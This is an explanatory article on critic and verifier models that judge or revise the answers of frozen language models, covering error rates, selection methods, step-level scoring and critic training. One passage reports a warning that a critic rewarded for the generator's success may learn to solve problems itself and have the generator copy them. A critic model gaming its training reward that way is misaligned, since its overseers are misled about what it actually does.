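# Critic models for frozen language models: how they work, and when judging answers is easier than producing them

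## What a critic does and what "frozen" means

A language model produces text in response to text, and its answers can be fluent whether or not they are right. One common remedy is to have a second model, called the critic, judge each answer from the first, called the generator. People who set up such a pair often train only the critic and leave the generator as its developer released it. Engineers then call the generator frozen. The rationale is that judging a proposed answer should be easier than producing a correct one, which is true for some tasks but doubtful for others.

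Papers use different names for the two roles. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses "generator" and "verifier", *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses "solver" and "verifier", and *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses "student" and "advisor". The advisor often gives advice before the student has tried anything, so it is strictly a critic only in the version where it comments on the student's first attempt.

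### A question about loaves

A shop sells 40 loaves on Monday and half as many again on Tuesday. How many does it sell in all? "Half as many again" means 40 plus half of 40, so Tuesday's sales are 60 and the total is 100.

Before answering a question like this, most current models write out some reasoning, which we call the rationale (the field's usual term is "chain of thought"). The rationale can go wrong through an arithmetic slip, such as correctly getting 60 for Tuesday but then adding 40 and 60 to get 110. It can also go wrong through a misreading, such as taking "half as many again" to mean "half as many", getting 20 for Tuesday, and correctly adding 40 and 20 to get 60. The misreading is harder to catch because every step follows from the one before.

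Zhou and colleagues define the two roles in symbols. The generator receives a question x and returns a response r, which consists of a rationale and a final answer a(r). The response is correct if a(r) equals the true answer, 100 in this case. The rationale doesn't affect correctness, so a response that reached 100 through faulty reasoning would count as correct. The critic receives the pair (x, r) and returns V(x, r), which is 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. The critic does not receive the true answer, which researchers use afterwards to grade the critic.

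### Weights, and what freezing them leaves free

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as components that a model learns from data during training. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on additional data. A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed.

A frozen model's behaviour can still change, because its output depends on its input as well as its weights. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) relies on this. The generator in that paper is an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a search engine. When the agent consults the critic, the system appends the critic's comments to the text the agent has accumulated, and the agent picks its next step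 from that longer text. Training updates only the critic's weights. In the same way, a generator that answered 110 might answer 100 on a second try if its input included a note about the addition.

Generators also choose their words partly at random. A frozen model asked the loaf question ten times in the same words can answer 100 on some tries and 110 or 60 on others.

### The other "critic"

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, has had its own "critic" for a long time, and it is a different object. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, describe how it works for language models. It is a value function: given a question x and the part of a response written so far, it estimates the reward still to come,

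V(x, y₍<t₎) ≈ E[ r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + … ],

where y₍<t₎ is the text before position t, each r is a reward, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. Suppose the only reward arrives at the end, 1 for an answer of 100 and 0 for anything else, with no discounting. The value of a half-written response is then just the probability that the generator will finish at 100. After "Tuesday's sales are 20, so" that probability is low.

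The value function exists to train the generator. Its estimates are used to calculate updates to the generator's weights, and engineers must keep refitting it as the generator changes. A frozen generator's weights don't change, so neither step is needed. In the pipeline that Besta and colleagues describe, the generator learns while the reward model, a separate model that scores complete responses, stays frozen. That reward model is much closer to the kind of critic used with a frozen generator, and an engineer can use a reward model as a critic without training the generator.

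### Scores, verdicts and critiques

A critic can return a score, a verdict or a critique. A score is a number, such as 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the response that ended in 110. A verdict is a decision, in this case "incorrect". A critique is written feedback, such as "Sixty loaves for Tuesday is right. Check the last addition: 40 and 60 do not make 110."

The three overlap. Choosing a cut-off turns a score into a verdict, but a verdict can't be turned back into a score. The critics that Zhou and colleagues study write out their reasoning and then finish with "Correct" or "Incorrect", so they produce something like a critique before the verdict. A score can apply to the whole response or to each step. Step-by-step scoring would give the loaf slip a high mark for Tuesday's 60 and a low one for the sum, which shows the reader where the error is but not what it is.

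Critiques differ in how much of the solution they supply. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) built critics for coding agents. At regular intervals, the critic records whether the agent has made each of 12 predefined types of error, with the evidence and a way to recover. It is not allowed to suggest actual commands or code changes. A critique of this kind might be "check the last addition", but not "the answer is 100", which is a solution. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that if training rewards a critic whenever the generator ends up right, and the problem is self-contained like the loaf question, the critic may learn to solve the problem itself and have the generator copy the result.

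A system can use the critic's output in four main ways. It can have the generator respond several times and keep a response that the critic accepts or scores highly. It can give the critique back to the generator to prompt a revision. It can also withhold an answer that the critic rejects, which makes sense where a wrong answer is worse than none. Researchers seldom withhold answers in experiments. When the critic in Zhou and colleagues' study rejects every response to a question, they score the question as if there were no critic, and Lu and colleagues keep the last of ten attempts even when the critic has rejected all ten.

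The fourth use is to inform a person. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using language models in economic theory, has one model attack claims that another helped derive, and treats each objection as a lead for the economist to follow up. Sorting the objections takes the economist's time because some are mistaken, for instance when the critic assumed a different convention. A claim that survives may still be wrong, because the critic may have missed a flaw.

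### Two ways to be wrong

A critic can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, and a single accuracy figure blurs the two. Suppose the generator answers the loaf question 100 times and the critic gives a verdict on each response, with these (invented) results:

| Generator's answer | Critic accepts | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (correct) | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| 110 (slip) | 1 | 24 | 25 |
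| 60 (misreading) | 9 | 6 | 15 |

The true acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that the critic accepts, here 54 out of 60, or 90%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a critic that accepts every answer has a true acceptance rate of 100%. The 25% also averages over different kinds of error. This critic accepts 4% of the slips and 60% of the misreadings, so its false acceptance rate would be much higher with a generator that added correctly but misread questions.

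Real checkers can also make one kind of error much more often than the other. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, cites a rule-based checker that produced 10.4% false negatives (correct answers rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers accepted) on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Such a checker uses fixed rules to compare the response with an answer key, so it errs mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "one hundred" for "100". In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. A critic without the answer key can't use this comparison to guard against accepting wrong answers.

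Papers differ in how they use "false positive" and "false negative". Usually the positive event is acceptance, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the critic accepted. Lu and colleagues use the terms this way, as does *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), where a false positive is typically a proof whose error the critic missed. If the critic is instead treated as an error detector, the positive event is detecting an error, so a false positive is a correct answer that the critic rejected. *Theorist Toolbox* uses this second convention, as do Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) in *When Verification Fails*.

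The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer 198 graduate-level science questions and then judge its own answers. With their plainest instructions, they count 82 false positives and 54 false negatives. All 82 false positives are rejections, 26 of correct answers and 56 of wrong answers for reasons unrelated to the actual mistake. The researchers call those 56 lucky catches. The 54 false negatives are wrong answers the model accepted. A reader who assumed the usual convention would think it had accepted 82 wrong answers. The model was not a good judge of its own answers, accepting 43 of the 69 correct ones (62%) and 54 of the 129 wrong ones (42%).

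Measuring both rates also requires knowing which answers are correct. *Pessimistic Verification* examined proofs that the data set labelled correct but a critic had rejected. Many of the rejections by the strongest models were justified, because those models had found serious errors that the human annotators had missed.

### Why leave the generator alone

The most obvious reason to keep a generator frozen is that most people have no choice. Companies offer models such as GPT-5 and Claude as services, so customers can send text and get text back but cannot access the weights. Some providers will fine-tune certain models for a customer, but on their own terms. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter, lag behind the best proprietary ones by several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). So anyone who wants the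 strongest available generator usually has to use it frozen. They can still train a critic for it, because that requires only the generator's outputs. Asawa and colleagues, who make this argument most directly, also expect that training the generator would work better wherever the weights are available.

Training a small critic and leaving the large model frozen also saves computation and memory. Besta and colleagues estimate that a training pass through a model takes about three times the computation of running it on the same text, and it needs a good deal of extra memory. Both requirements are lower for a small model than for a large one. Gandhi and colleagues, for example, trained critics of 4 and 8 billion parameters to guide coding agents of up to 120 billion.

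The saving is smaller than it looks, because training the critic still requires running the generator. Asawa and colleagues calculated that a modest training run, with 200 examples, 20 passes over them and 8 pieces of advice per example, would take 32,000 calls to the generator. They estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so they trained their advisors with cheaper models and then moved them to the expensive ones. The critic also adds its own cost every time it runs. When Gandhi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model, as critic for the much smaller Qwen3-32B, the share of a set of real software issues that the agent resolved rose from 8.8% to 26.8%, but the cost per issue rose from $0.05 to $0.28. However, one of their small trained critics cut the cost for another agent from $0.07 to $0.03, because the agent finished in fewer steps.

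A third attraction is that one critic can serve several generators. Gandhi and colleagues used a single trained critic with six coding agents, and all six improved by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. Polezhaev and colleagues trained their critic with one 4-billion-parameter generator, then paired it with three others it had not been trained with. Success rose by 9 to 13 points on questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages. When the agents had to search Wikipedia for the facts, the gains ranged from less than 1 point to 6. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) gives a reason not to expect too much from sharing a critic. It starts from the premise that a critique is useful only if the particular generator can act on it, and therefore trains critic and generator in alternation.

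Finally, freezing a model avoids the side effects of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model for one task can make it worse at others (catastrophic forgetting). It can also weaken the model's safety training, even when the new data are harmless and nobody intends it (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). A frozen generator keeps whatever abilities and safety training it had. Asawa and colleagues checked this with advisors trained to match readers' preferences, in book reviews for example. On MATH-500, the generator did about as well with these advisors as it did alone.

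That protection covers the generator's weights, but the combined system's answers can still get worse. On a set of tax calculations in the same study, GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time alone and 52.0% of the time with comments from an advisor that had not yet been trained.

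## Using a critic to choose among answers

The simplest way to improve answers with a critic is to have it choose among several responses to the same question. This can help only if at least one response is correct and the critic tends to favour it.

### Picking one response from several

Suppose the generator answers the loaf question five times and a critic scores each response, with these (invented) results. The correct answer is 100.

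| Response | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.75 |

Majority voting doesn't use the critic and returns the most common answer. Here that is 60, because three of the five responses share the misreading. Best-of-N selection returns the highest-scoring of N responses. Here that is response 3, so the answer is again 60. Rejection sampling goes through the responses in order and returns the first one the critic accepts. With a cut-off of 0.5, that is response 2, so the answer is 100, but it would have been 60 if response 3 had come first.

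Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the responses that share an answer and returns the answer with the highest total. The three responses of 60 total 1.30 and the two of 100 total 1.45, so it returns 100. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) writes this as

ŷ = argmax_y Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y] · v(x, zᵢ, yᵢ),

where zᵢ is the rationale of response i, yᵢ is its answer, and v is the critic's probability that the response is correct. The paper proposed it for cases like this one, where most responses go wrong in the same way and a minority are sound.

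Weighted voting also breaks ties. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) tested it on MATH-500 with a compressed 7-billion-parameter generator. The generator scored 71.0% with one response and 70.0% with a majority vote over two, since a majority vote can't break a tie between two different answers. Weighted voting over the same two responses reached 72.7%. Both kinds of voting rely on multiple responses giving the same answer, so they are of little use for proofs or programs, where two responses are rarely identical.

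### How scoring critics are built

The standard method comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), published when large language models still failed many grade-school word problems. The team collected 8,500 such problems in a data set called GSM8K. They briefly fine-tuned a generator on the training problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the critic, to predict these labels. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions to a new problem, and the system submitted the one the critic scored highest. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a critic of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model answering alone.

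Cobbe and colleagues justified the method partly by arguing that verifying is generally simpler than generating. Their results suggest that the critic may not have been verifying very thoroughly. A large generator with a small critic did much better than a small generator with a large critic, and the researchers suspected that the critic often relied on coarse heuristics. With too few training problems, the critic did not help.

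A critic of this kind is a classifier that returns the probability that the answer is correct. Its training labels are easy to produce because a program can compare final answers with an answer key. But the program doesn't check the rationale, so it labels some solutions correct even though they reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

Step-by-step critics avoid this by learning from a label on each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label the steps of 75,000 solutions, which produced about 800,000 labels. Their critic estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplying these probabilities gives the score for the whole solution. In the loaf response that ended in 110, if the critic gave 0.95 to Tuesday's 60 and 0.08 to the faulty sum, the response would score about 0.08. Multiplying also tends to lower the scores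 of longer solutions, since twenty steps at 0.98 each give about 0.67.

This critic picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems when choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem from a fixed generator. A whole-answer classifier did only slightly better than majority voting, and the step-by-step critic's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. Combining the step-by-step critic with weighted voting did not noticeably improve its results. Because the two critics had been trained on different data, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large critic instead of people to label them. The model trained on step labels still did clearly better.

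A generative verifier gives its judgement in words. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In the stronger version, the critic writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and the score is the average probability of "Yes" across 32 attempts. To get training examples, the researchers had another model write critiques while it could see a correct solution, and kept those that reached the right verdict. The trained critic works without the correct solution.

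One of their examples is about a man who cancels a $60 cable package. He takes Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for the pair. The proposed solution used $10 as the full price of both, so it priced the pair at $8 instead of $16 and got a saving of $42 instead of $34. A classifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the price of the pair as $16 and scored the solution 0.0015. The error is a misreading, like the one in the loaf question, and the critic caught it by solving part of the problem again.

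Gemini 1.0 Pro's score on GSM8K rose from 73% to 93.4% when a 9-billion-parameter verifier of this type chose among its solutions. A verifier trained only on grade-school problems also raised the score on much harder competition problems from 28% to 44.6%. In both cases, the verifier beat a classifier that chose from the same solutions.

### What an acceptance is worth

How much a critic helps depends on its two error rates and on how often the generator is right. Let p be the generator's accuracy, t the critic's true acceptance rate and f its false acceptance rate. Of all the generator's answers, a share p·t are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)·f are wrong and accepted. The precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct, is therefore

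precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

In the earlier table of 100 verdicts on the loaf question, the critic accepted 54 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so its precision was 54/64, or 0.84. Suppose a weaker critic accepts 90% of correct answers (t = 0.9) and 40% of wrong ones (f = 0.4). If the generator is right 60% of the time, this critic's precision is 0.54/0.70 = 0.77. If the generator is right only 10% of the time, precision falls to 0.09/0.45 = 0.20, because there are now nine wrong answers for every correct one and the critic still accepts 40% of the wrong ones.

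Subtracting p from the precision shows when the critic helps:

precision − p = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

As long as the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, everything on the right-hand side except t − f is positive. So the critic helps exactly when t is greater than f. It doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. For example, a critic that can't add could still use the fact that "half as many again" means more to rule out any total that isn't above 80. It would accept every 100 and every 110, and reject every 60. Of the 100 answers in the earlier table, it would accept 60 correct ones and 25 wrong ones, which raises accuracy from 60% to 71%.

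Equivalently, the odds that an accepted answer is correct are p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f. The weaker critic has a t/f of 2.25, so it multiplies the odds by 2.25 whatever the generator's accuracy. Halving f raises precision as much as doubling t, and t is usually too high to double.

Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as precision minus the generator's accuracy. It is 0.17 when p is 0.6 and 0.10 when p is 0.1.

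Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a more general quantity, the generation-verification gap, which also covers scores and graded quality. For each question, they multiply the probability of each response by a weight that depends on the critic's score, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The gap is the average quality of responses after this reweighting minus the average quality before it. Reweighting is the same as rejection sampling when the weight is 1 for scores above a cut-off and 0 for scores below it. A generator that is 99% accurate can have a gap of at most 0.01, so they also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible on that question. They use these measures mainly to study models that judge their own answers.

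Lu and colleagues tested whether verifier gain predicts real improvements by pairing each of 12 models as generator with each of the same 12 as critic, for 144 pairs. The generator kept answering a question until the critic accepted an answer, up to ten times. Pairs with a higher verifier gain did improve more, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three. Comparing pairs by verifier gain also takes little computation, since it needs only one round of verdicts. However, a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted improvements are the right size, and there is reason to expect them to be too large.

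### Why pooled precision can mislead

Lu and colleagues calculate precision over a whole data set and state that accuracy under unlimited resampling converges to it. This holds for a single question or for questions of equal difficulty. Suppose instead that a test has two questions, and the generator always solves question A but solves question B only 1% of the time. The critic accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, so t = 1 and f = 0.5.

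The generator's accuracy is 0.505. Pooling the two questions gives a precision of 0.505 / (0.505 + 0.495 × 0.5) = 0.67, which suggests a gain of almost 17 points. But if the system resamples answers to each question until the critic accepts one, question A always ends with a correct answer, while the accepted answer to question B is correct with probability 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5), or about 0.02. The average accuracy is then 0.51, a gain of half a point.

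The two figures differ because resampling gives every question one accepted answer, whereas pooled precision weights each question by how often the critic accepts its answers. Question A contributes about twice as many acceptances as question B. If t and f are the same for every question and t is greater than f, the critic accepts more answers on easy questions, so pooled precision is higher than the accuracy from resampling when difficulty varies and equal to it otherwise.

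Pooled precision is the right figure for a different system, one that generates a single answer to each question and publishes it only if the critic accepts it. In the example, 67% of published answers would be correct, and the system would withhold about a quarter of its answers, all of them wrong.

In practice, the critic's error rates also vary with question difficulty, which adds to the problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured how much accuracy on graduate-level science questions improved when each verdict came from a majority of nine calls to language-model judges instead of a single call. With 64 responses per question, accuracy improved by 4.8 points. A forecast based on acceptance rates pooled across questions predicted an improvement of 10.0 points, while one based on each question's own rates predicted 4.6.

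### Why more samples cannot repair false acceptances

For a single question, Iyengar derives the chance of submitting a correct answer after N responses, when the system picks at random among the accepted ones and counts it as a failure if there are none:

S_N = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = p·t + (1 − p)·f.

Here s is the chance that the critic accepts any one response, so the term in brackets is the chance that it accepts at least one of the N. With p = 0.6, t = 0.9 and f = 0.4, the result is 0.54 for one response, 0.70 for two and 0.75 for three, and it levels off at 0.77 as N grows. With a single response, the critic lowers accuracy because it rejects some correct answers and has no others to choose from. Iyengar found the same effect with a coding agent given one attempt per software issue, where filtering through a critic lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

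Extra responses only affect the term in brackets. They make the critic more likely to accept something, but they don't change the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. For a sound checker, a program that never accepts a wrong answer to the formal problem it checks, f is zero and precision is 1. If it rejects some correct proofs, the generator can produce more attempts.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed how this ceiling applies to code. They had models write short programs, used the small set of tests that came with each task as the critic, and checked the programs that passed against a much larger set of hidden tests. Programs that passed the small set were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some weak models, these programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of resampling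 would let those models catch up.

In a second experiment, a correct program earned 1 point and a wrong program that passed the tests lost 4 points, with no penalty for computation. The best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. The generator solves the easy tasks early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty for wrong programs is large enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

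Iyengar's results on the same kind of task seem to show the opposite: the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The results differ because Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass. A strong model's errors are harder to catch, but it makes far fewer of them. If the strong model is right 90% of the time, the weak one is right 10% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program, then about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 12% of the weak model's.

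Increasing N improves best-of-N selection only up to a point. As N grows, the winning response comes from further up the range of scores, so accuracy depends on how often the highest-scoring responses are correct. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. They suspected that a large enough search finds incorrect solutions that the critic scores highly. Taking a vote among several top-scoring solutions was more accurate than choosing the single highest. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

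Another option is to spend the computation on more verdicts per response. By the odds formula, this raises precision only if it raises t/f. Iyengar tested it with a pool of eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, going from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, and final accuracy hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote did not correct those mistakes. On the graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less. The majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call did, which produced the 4.8-point improvement.

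### Finer scores and combined critics

The possible gain from a better critic depends on how often the generator produces a correct response that the system fails to pick. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. An oracle (an imaginary critic that never errs) would solve 98.9% of the tasks if it could choose from every attempt on the public leaderboard, which includes attempts by many different systems. The paper's own critic chose among only five attempts per task, all by GPT-5.5, and an oracle choosing from those would solve 92.1%. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time on average, and choosing with the critic raised that to 86.5%, a gain of 3.4 of the 9 percentage points available. On a set of real software issues, the critic gained 2.1 of 8.3 points.

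The critic was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and lighter model than the generator, with no extra training. The improvement came from how the researchers calculated its scores. A language model asked for a score from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each number, and an ordinary judge outputs only the most likely one. It outputs 4 whether the probabilities are 60% for 4 and 40% for 5, or 95% for 4 and 5% for 5. Kwok and colleagues average the scores, weighted by probability, which gives 4.40 in the first case and 4.05 in the second. They also use a 20-point scale, score three criteria separately and repeat each evaluation.

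Ordinary scores tied in 27% of comparisons between two attempts, while averaged scores never tied. In one case, the critic compared a correct attempt with a failed one 100 times. Ordinary scores favoured the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times, so breaking the ties at random would give about 56 correct choices. Averaged scores favoured the correct attempt 69 times on the 5-point scale and 77 times on the 20-point scale, so the probabilities that ordinary scores discard do contain useful information. However, averaged scores also favoured the failed attempt 31 and 23 times, which ordinary scores never did.

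Several weak critics can also do better together than any one of them. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 open models in a system called Weaver. (Their "generation-verification gap" is the share of questions with at least one correct response minus the share for which the system picks a correct one. A smaller gap is therefore better, the opposite of Song and colleagues' sense.) A plain average of the scores gives bad critics as much weight as good ones. Learning the weights from labelled answers fixes that but takes many labels. With labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by 20 points on average.

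Weaver instead estimates each critic's reliability mostly from how often the critics agree. If two critics err independently, the share of responses that both accept is

p·t₁·t₂ + (1 − p)·f₁·f₂.

A handful of labelled questions is enough to estimate p, which leaves the critics' error rates unknown. One pair of critics doesn't provide enough equations to find them, but 33 critics form 528 pairs. Weaver estimates the rates that best fit all the observed agreements and uses them to calculate the probability that each response is correct. A critic with a high t/f changes this probability a lot, while one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has no effect. *FUSE* (2026) combines critics without any labels.

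With 100 responses per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver averaged 87.7% accuracy over four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The first response alone averaged 68.4%, majority voting 72.2% and an oracle 91.9%. Running 33 critics takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained a single model of 400 million parameters to imitate the combined score. It kept about 98% of the performance while using less than a thousandth of the critics' computation.

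The assumption that critics err independently is doubtful. In data released by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, eight judges often accepted the same wrong MATH-500 answers. Iyengar also tried Weaver's combined scores on responses from an older Llama model. Picking the response with the highest score reached 86 to 93% on MATH-500, against about 81% for selection by judges. On a set of 646 graduate-level science questions, it reached about 43%, worse than the 46 to 49% from a single call to one judge.

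## Using a critic's written feedback to revise answers

When all of a generator's responses are wrong, choosing among them doesn't help, but written feedback can help the generator reach a new, correct answer. The generator may also respond to feedback by abandoning an answer that was already correct.

### How the loop works

With a frozen generator, the first round takes three model calls. The generator answers question x with a response r, the critic reads both and writes a critique c, and the generator then uses x, r and c to write a new response. The system can stop there or send the new response to the critic for another round. Many systems stop once the critic judges a response correct.

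A critique repairs a wrong answer only if the critic notices the error and the generator can act on the feedback. Suppose a response to the loaf question ended in 60 because the generator read "half as many again" as half of 40. The comment "Tuesday's figure is wrong" is accurate, but a generator that rechecks the figure under the same misreading will get 20 again. The comment "'half as many again' means 40 plus half of 40" corrects the misreading, so the generator can use it to recalculate the figure.

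How much revision helps depends on the generator, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the generator revises only the answers rejected by the critic from the earlier table, which accepts 90% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. Suppose also that the generator fixes half of the rejected wrong answers and keeps half of the rejected right ones. A wrong answer then becomes right with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and a right answer stays right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Accuracy rises from 60% to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 72%. If the generator could fix only a tenth of the rejected wrong answers, accuracy would stay at 0.57 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 60%, even though the critic's verdicts are the same.

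### Two early systems

Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023), in *REFINER*, trained critics on errors they had made themselves. They took correct equations for mathematical word problems and corrupted them, for example by swapping an operator, so they knew what was wrong with each one. A critic of 220 million parameters learned to name the type and position of the error, as in "the operator in #0 is incorrect". With this critic, an unmodified GPT-3.5 went from 67.1% to 70.6% on a set of such problems called SVAMP. When GPT-3.5 wrote its own feedback, it reached only 67.6%. (The study's smaller generators were not frozen, because the researchers trained them to use the feedback.)

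Accurate feedback did not always lead to a correct revision. Paul and colleagues examined 100 word problems by hand and found cases where the critique was right but the generator still wrote a wrong equation. They thought that the generator had failed to follow the critique or that the critique was ambiguous. If a critique only identifies a wrong operator, for instance, the generator must still find the right one. On a set of artificial logic puzzles, the critic raised GPT-3.5's share of correct intermediate steps from 14.3% to 21.1%, but its share of correct conclusions only from 40.6% to 42.1%.

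*RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023) rewarded a 770-million-parameter critic for its effect on the answers of a frozen GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters. One task was to sort a list of words alphabetically. The critic first learned from artificial errors, then from a reward that measured how close GPT-3's revised list was to the correct order.

GPT-3 alone sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly. Critiques from a critic trained only on artificial errors lowered this to 38.9%, probably because GPT-3's real errors were different. Training the critic with the reward raised accuracy to 66.1%, barely above the 65.9% that GPT-3 reached when its only feedback was the fixed instruction "Improve the answer." Over repeated rounds, the critic's feedback led GPT-3 to correct up to seven more lists, while the fixed instruction produced no gain and occasionally led it to scramble a list that was already right.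 The critic had a clearer advantage over the fixed instruction in planning everyday tasks. Even when the researchers supplied correct critiques, GPT-3 sorted only 75.9% of the lists correctly, so much of the remaining error came from how it used feedback.

### A two-state model of revision

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, describe repeated revision with two probabilities. Let a be the chance that a right answer stays right through one round, and b the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If pₙ is the accuracy after n rounds, then

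pₙ₊₁ = a·pₙ + b·(1 − pₙ).

Their examples start from an accuracy of 10%. With strong critiques, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, so one round gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 36%, and a second gives 0.9 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.64 ≈ 52%. With weak critiques, a = 0.7 and b = 0.15, and accuracy reaches 20.5% after one round and 26% after two.

Accuracy stops changing when a round spoils as many right answers as it repairs wrong ones. If p* is the accuracy at that point, then (1 − a)·p* = b·(1 − p*), so

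p* = b / (1 − a + b).

The limit is 0.3/0.4 = 75% for the strong critiques and 0.15/0.45 = 33% for the weak ones. Subtracting p* from both sides of the first equation gives pₙ₊₁ − p* = (a − b)(pₙ − p*), so with the strong critiques, each round shrinks the distance to the limit to 60% of what it was.

The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. If a generator that is right 90% of the time had the same a and b, one round would lower its accuracy to 84%, and further rounds would bring it down towards 75%. What counts as a good critic therefore depends on how often the generator is already right. When most answers are right, revision has more chances to spoil an answer than to fix one.

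The model also allows a comparison of revision with selection. Suppose a system draws fresh answers at 10% accuracy and keeps one that a critic accepts, where the critic accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. By the precision formula, accuracy levels off at 0.07/(0.07 + 0.18) = 28%. One round of revision with strong critiques already gives 36%. But Xie and colleagues chose these values for a simulation, so the comparison shows only that revision can be more accurate than selection.

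The model assumes that the system revises every answer in every round. It also assumes that a and b are the same for every question and every round, and that the chance of success depends only on whether the current answer is right. But real questions differ in difficulty. Early rounds repair the easy ones, so the remaining wrong answers are harder to repair and b should fall.

### Training a critic on program tests

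Xie and colleagues then trained a critic for programming problems, using a method they call CTRL. The generator and the critic both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters, and training changed only the critic's weights. The critic writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, but is instructed not to provide the solution.

The first stage of training gives the critic examples to imitate. The generator writes a program for each of 18,820 competition problems, and the researchers' software runs the program on test cases and turns the result into a hint. If the program passes every test, the hint is to give brief positive feedback. If it fails every test, the hint is to start over. If it fails only some, the hint includes a failing input with the expected and actual outputs. The model writes a critique using the hint, and the researchers then fine-tune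 it to write the same critique without the hint.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The critic writes eight critiques of the same program, and the frozen generator revises the program once for each. A critique earns a reward R of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the rest of its group:

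Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose two of the eight critiques lead to working programs. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is +1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the other six. The update makes the critic more likely to write critiques like the first two and less likely to write ones like the other six. If all eight succeed or all fail, the critic learns nothing from that program. The researchers first estimated each critique's worth with a value function (the older kind of "critic" in reinforcement learning), but its estimates were unstable.

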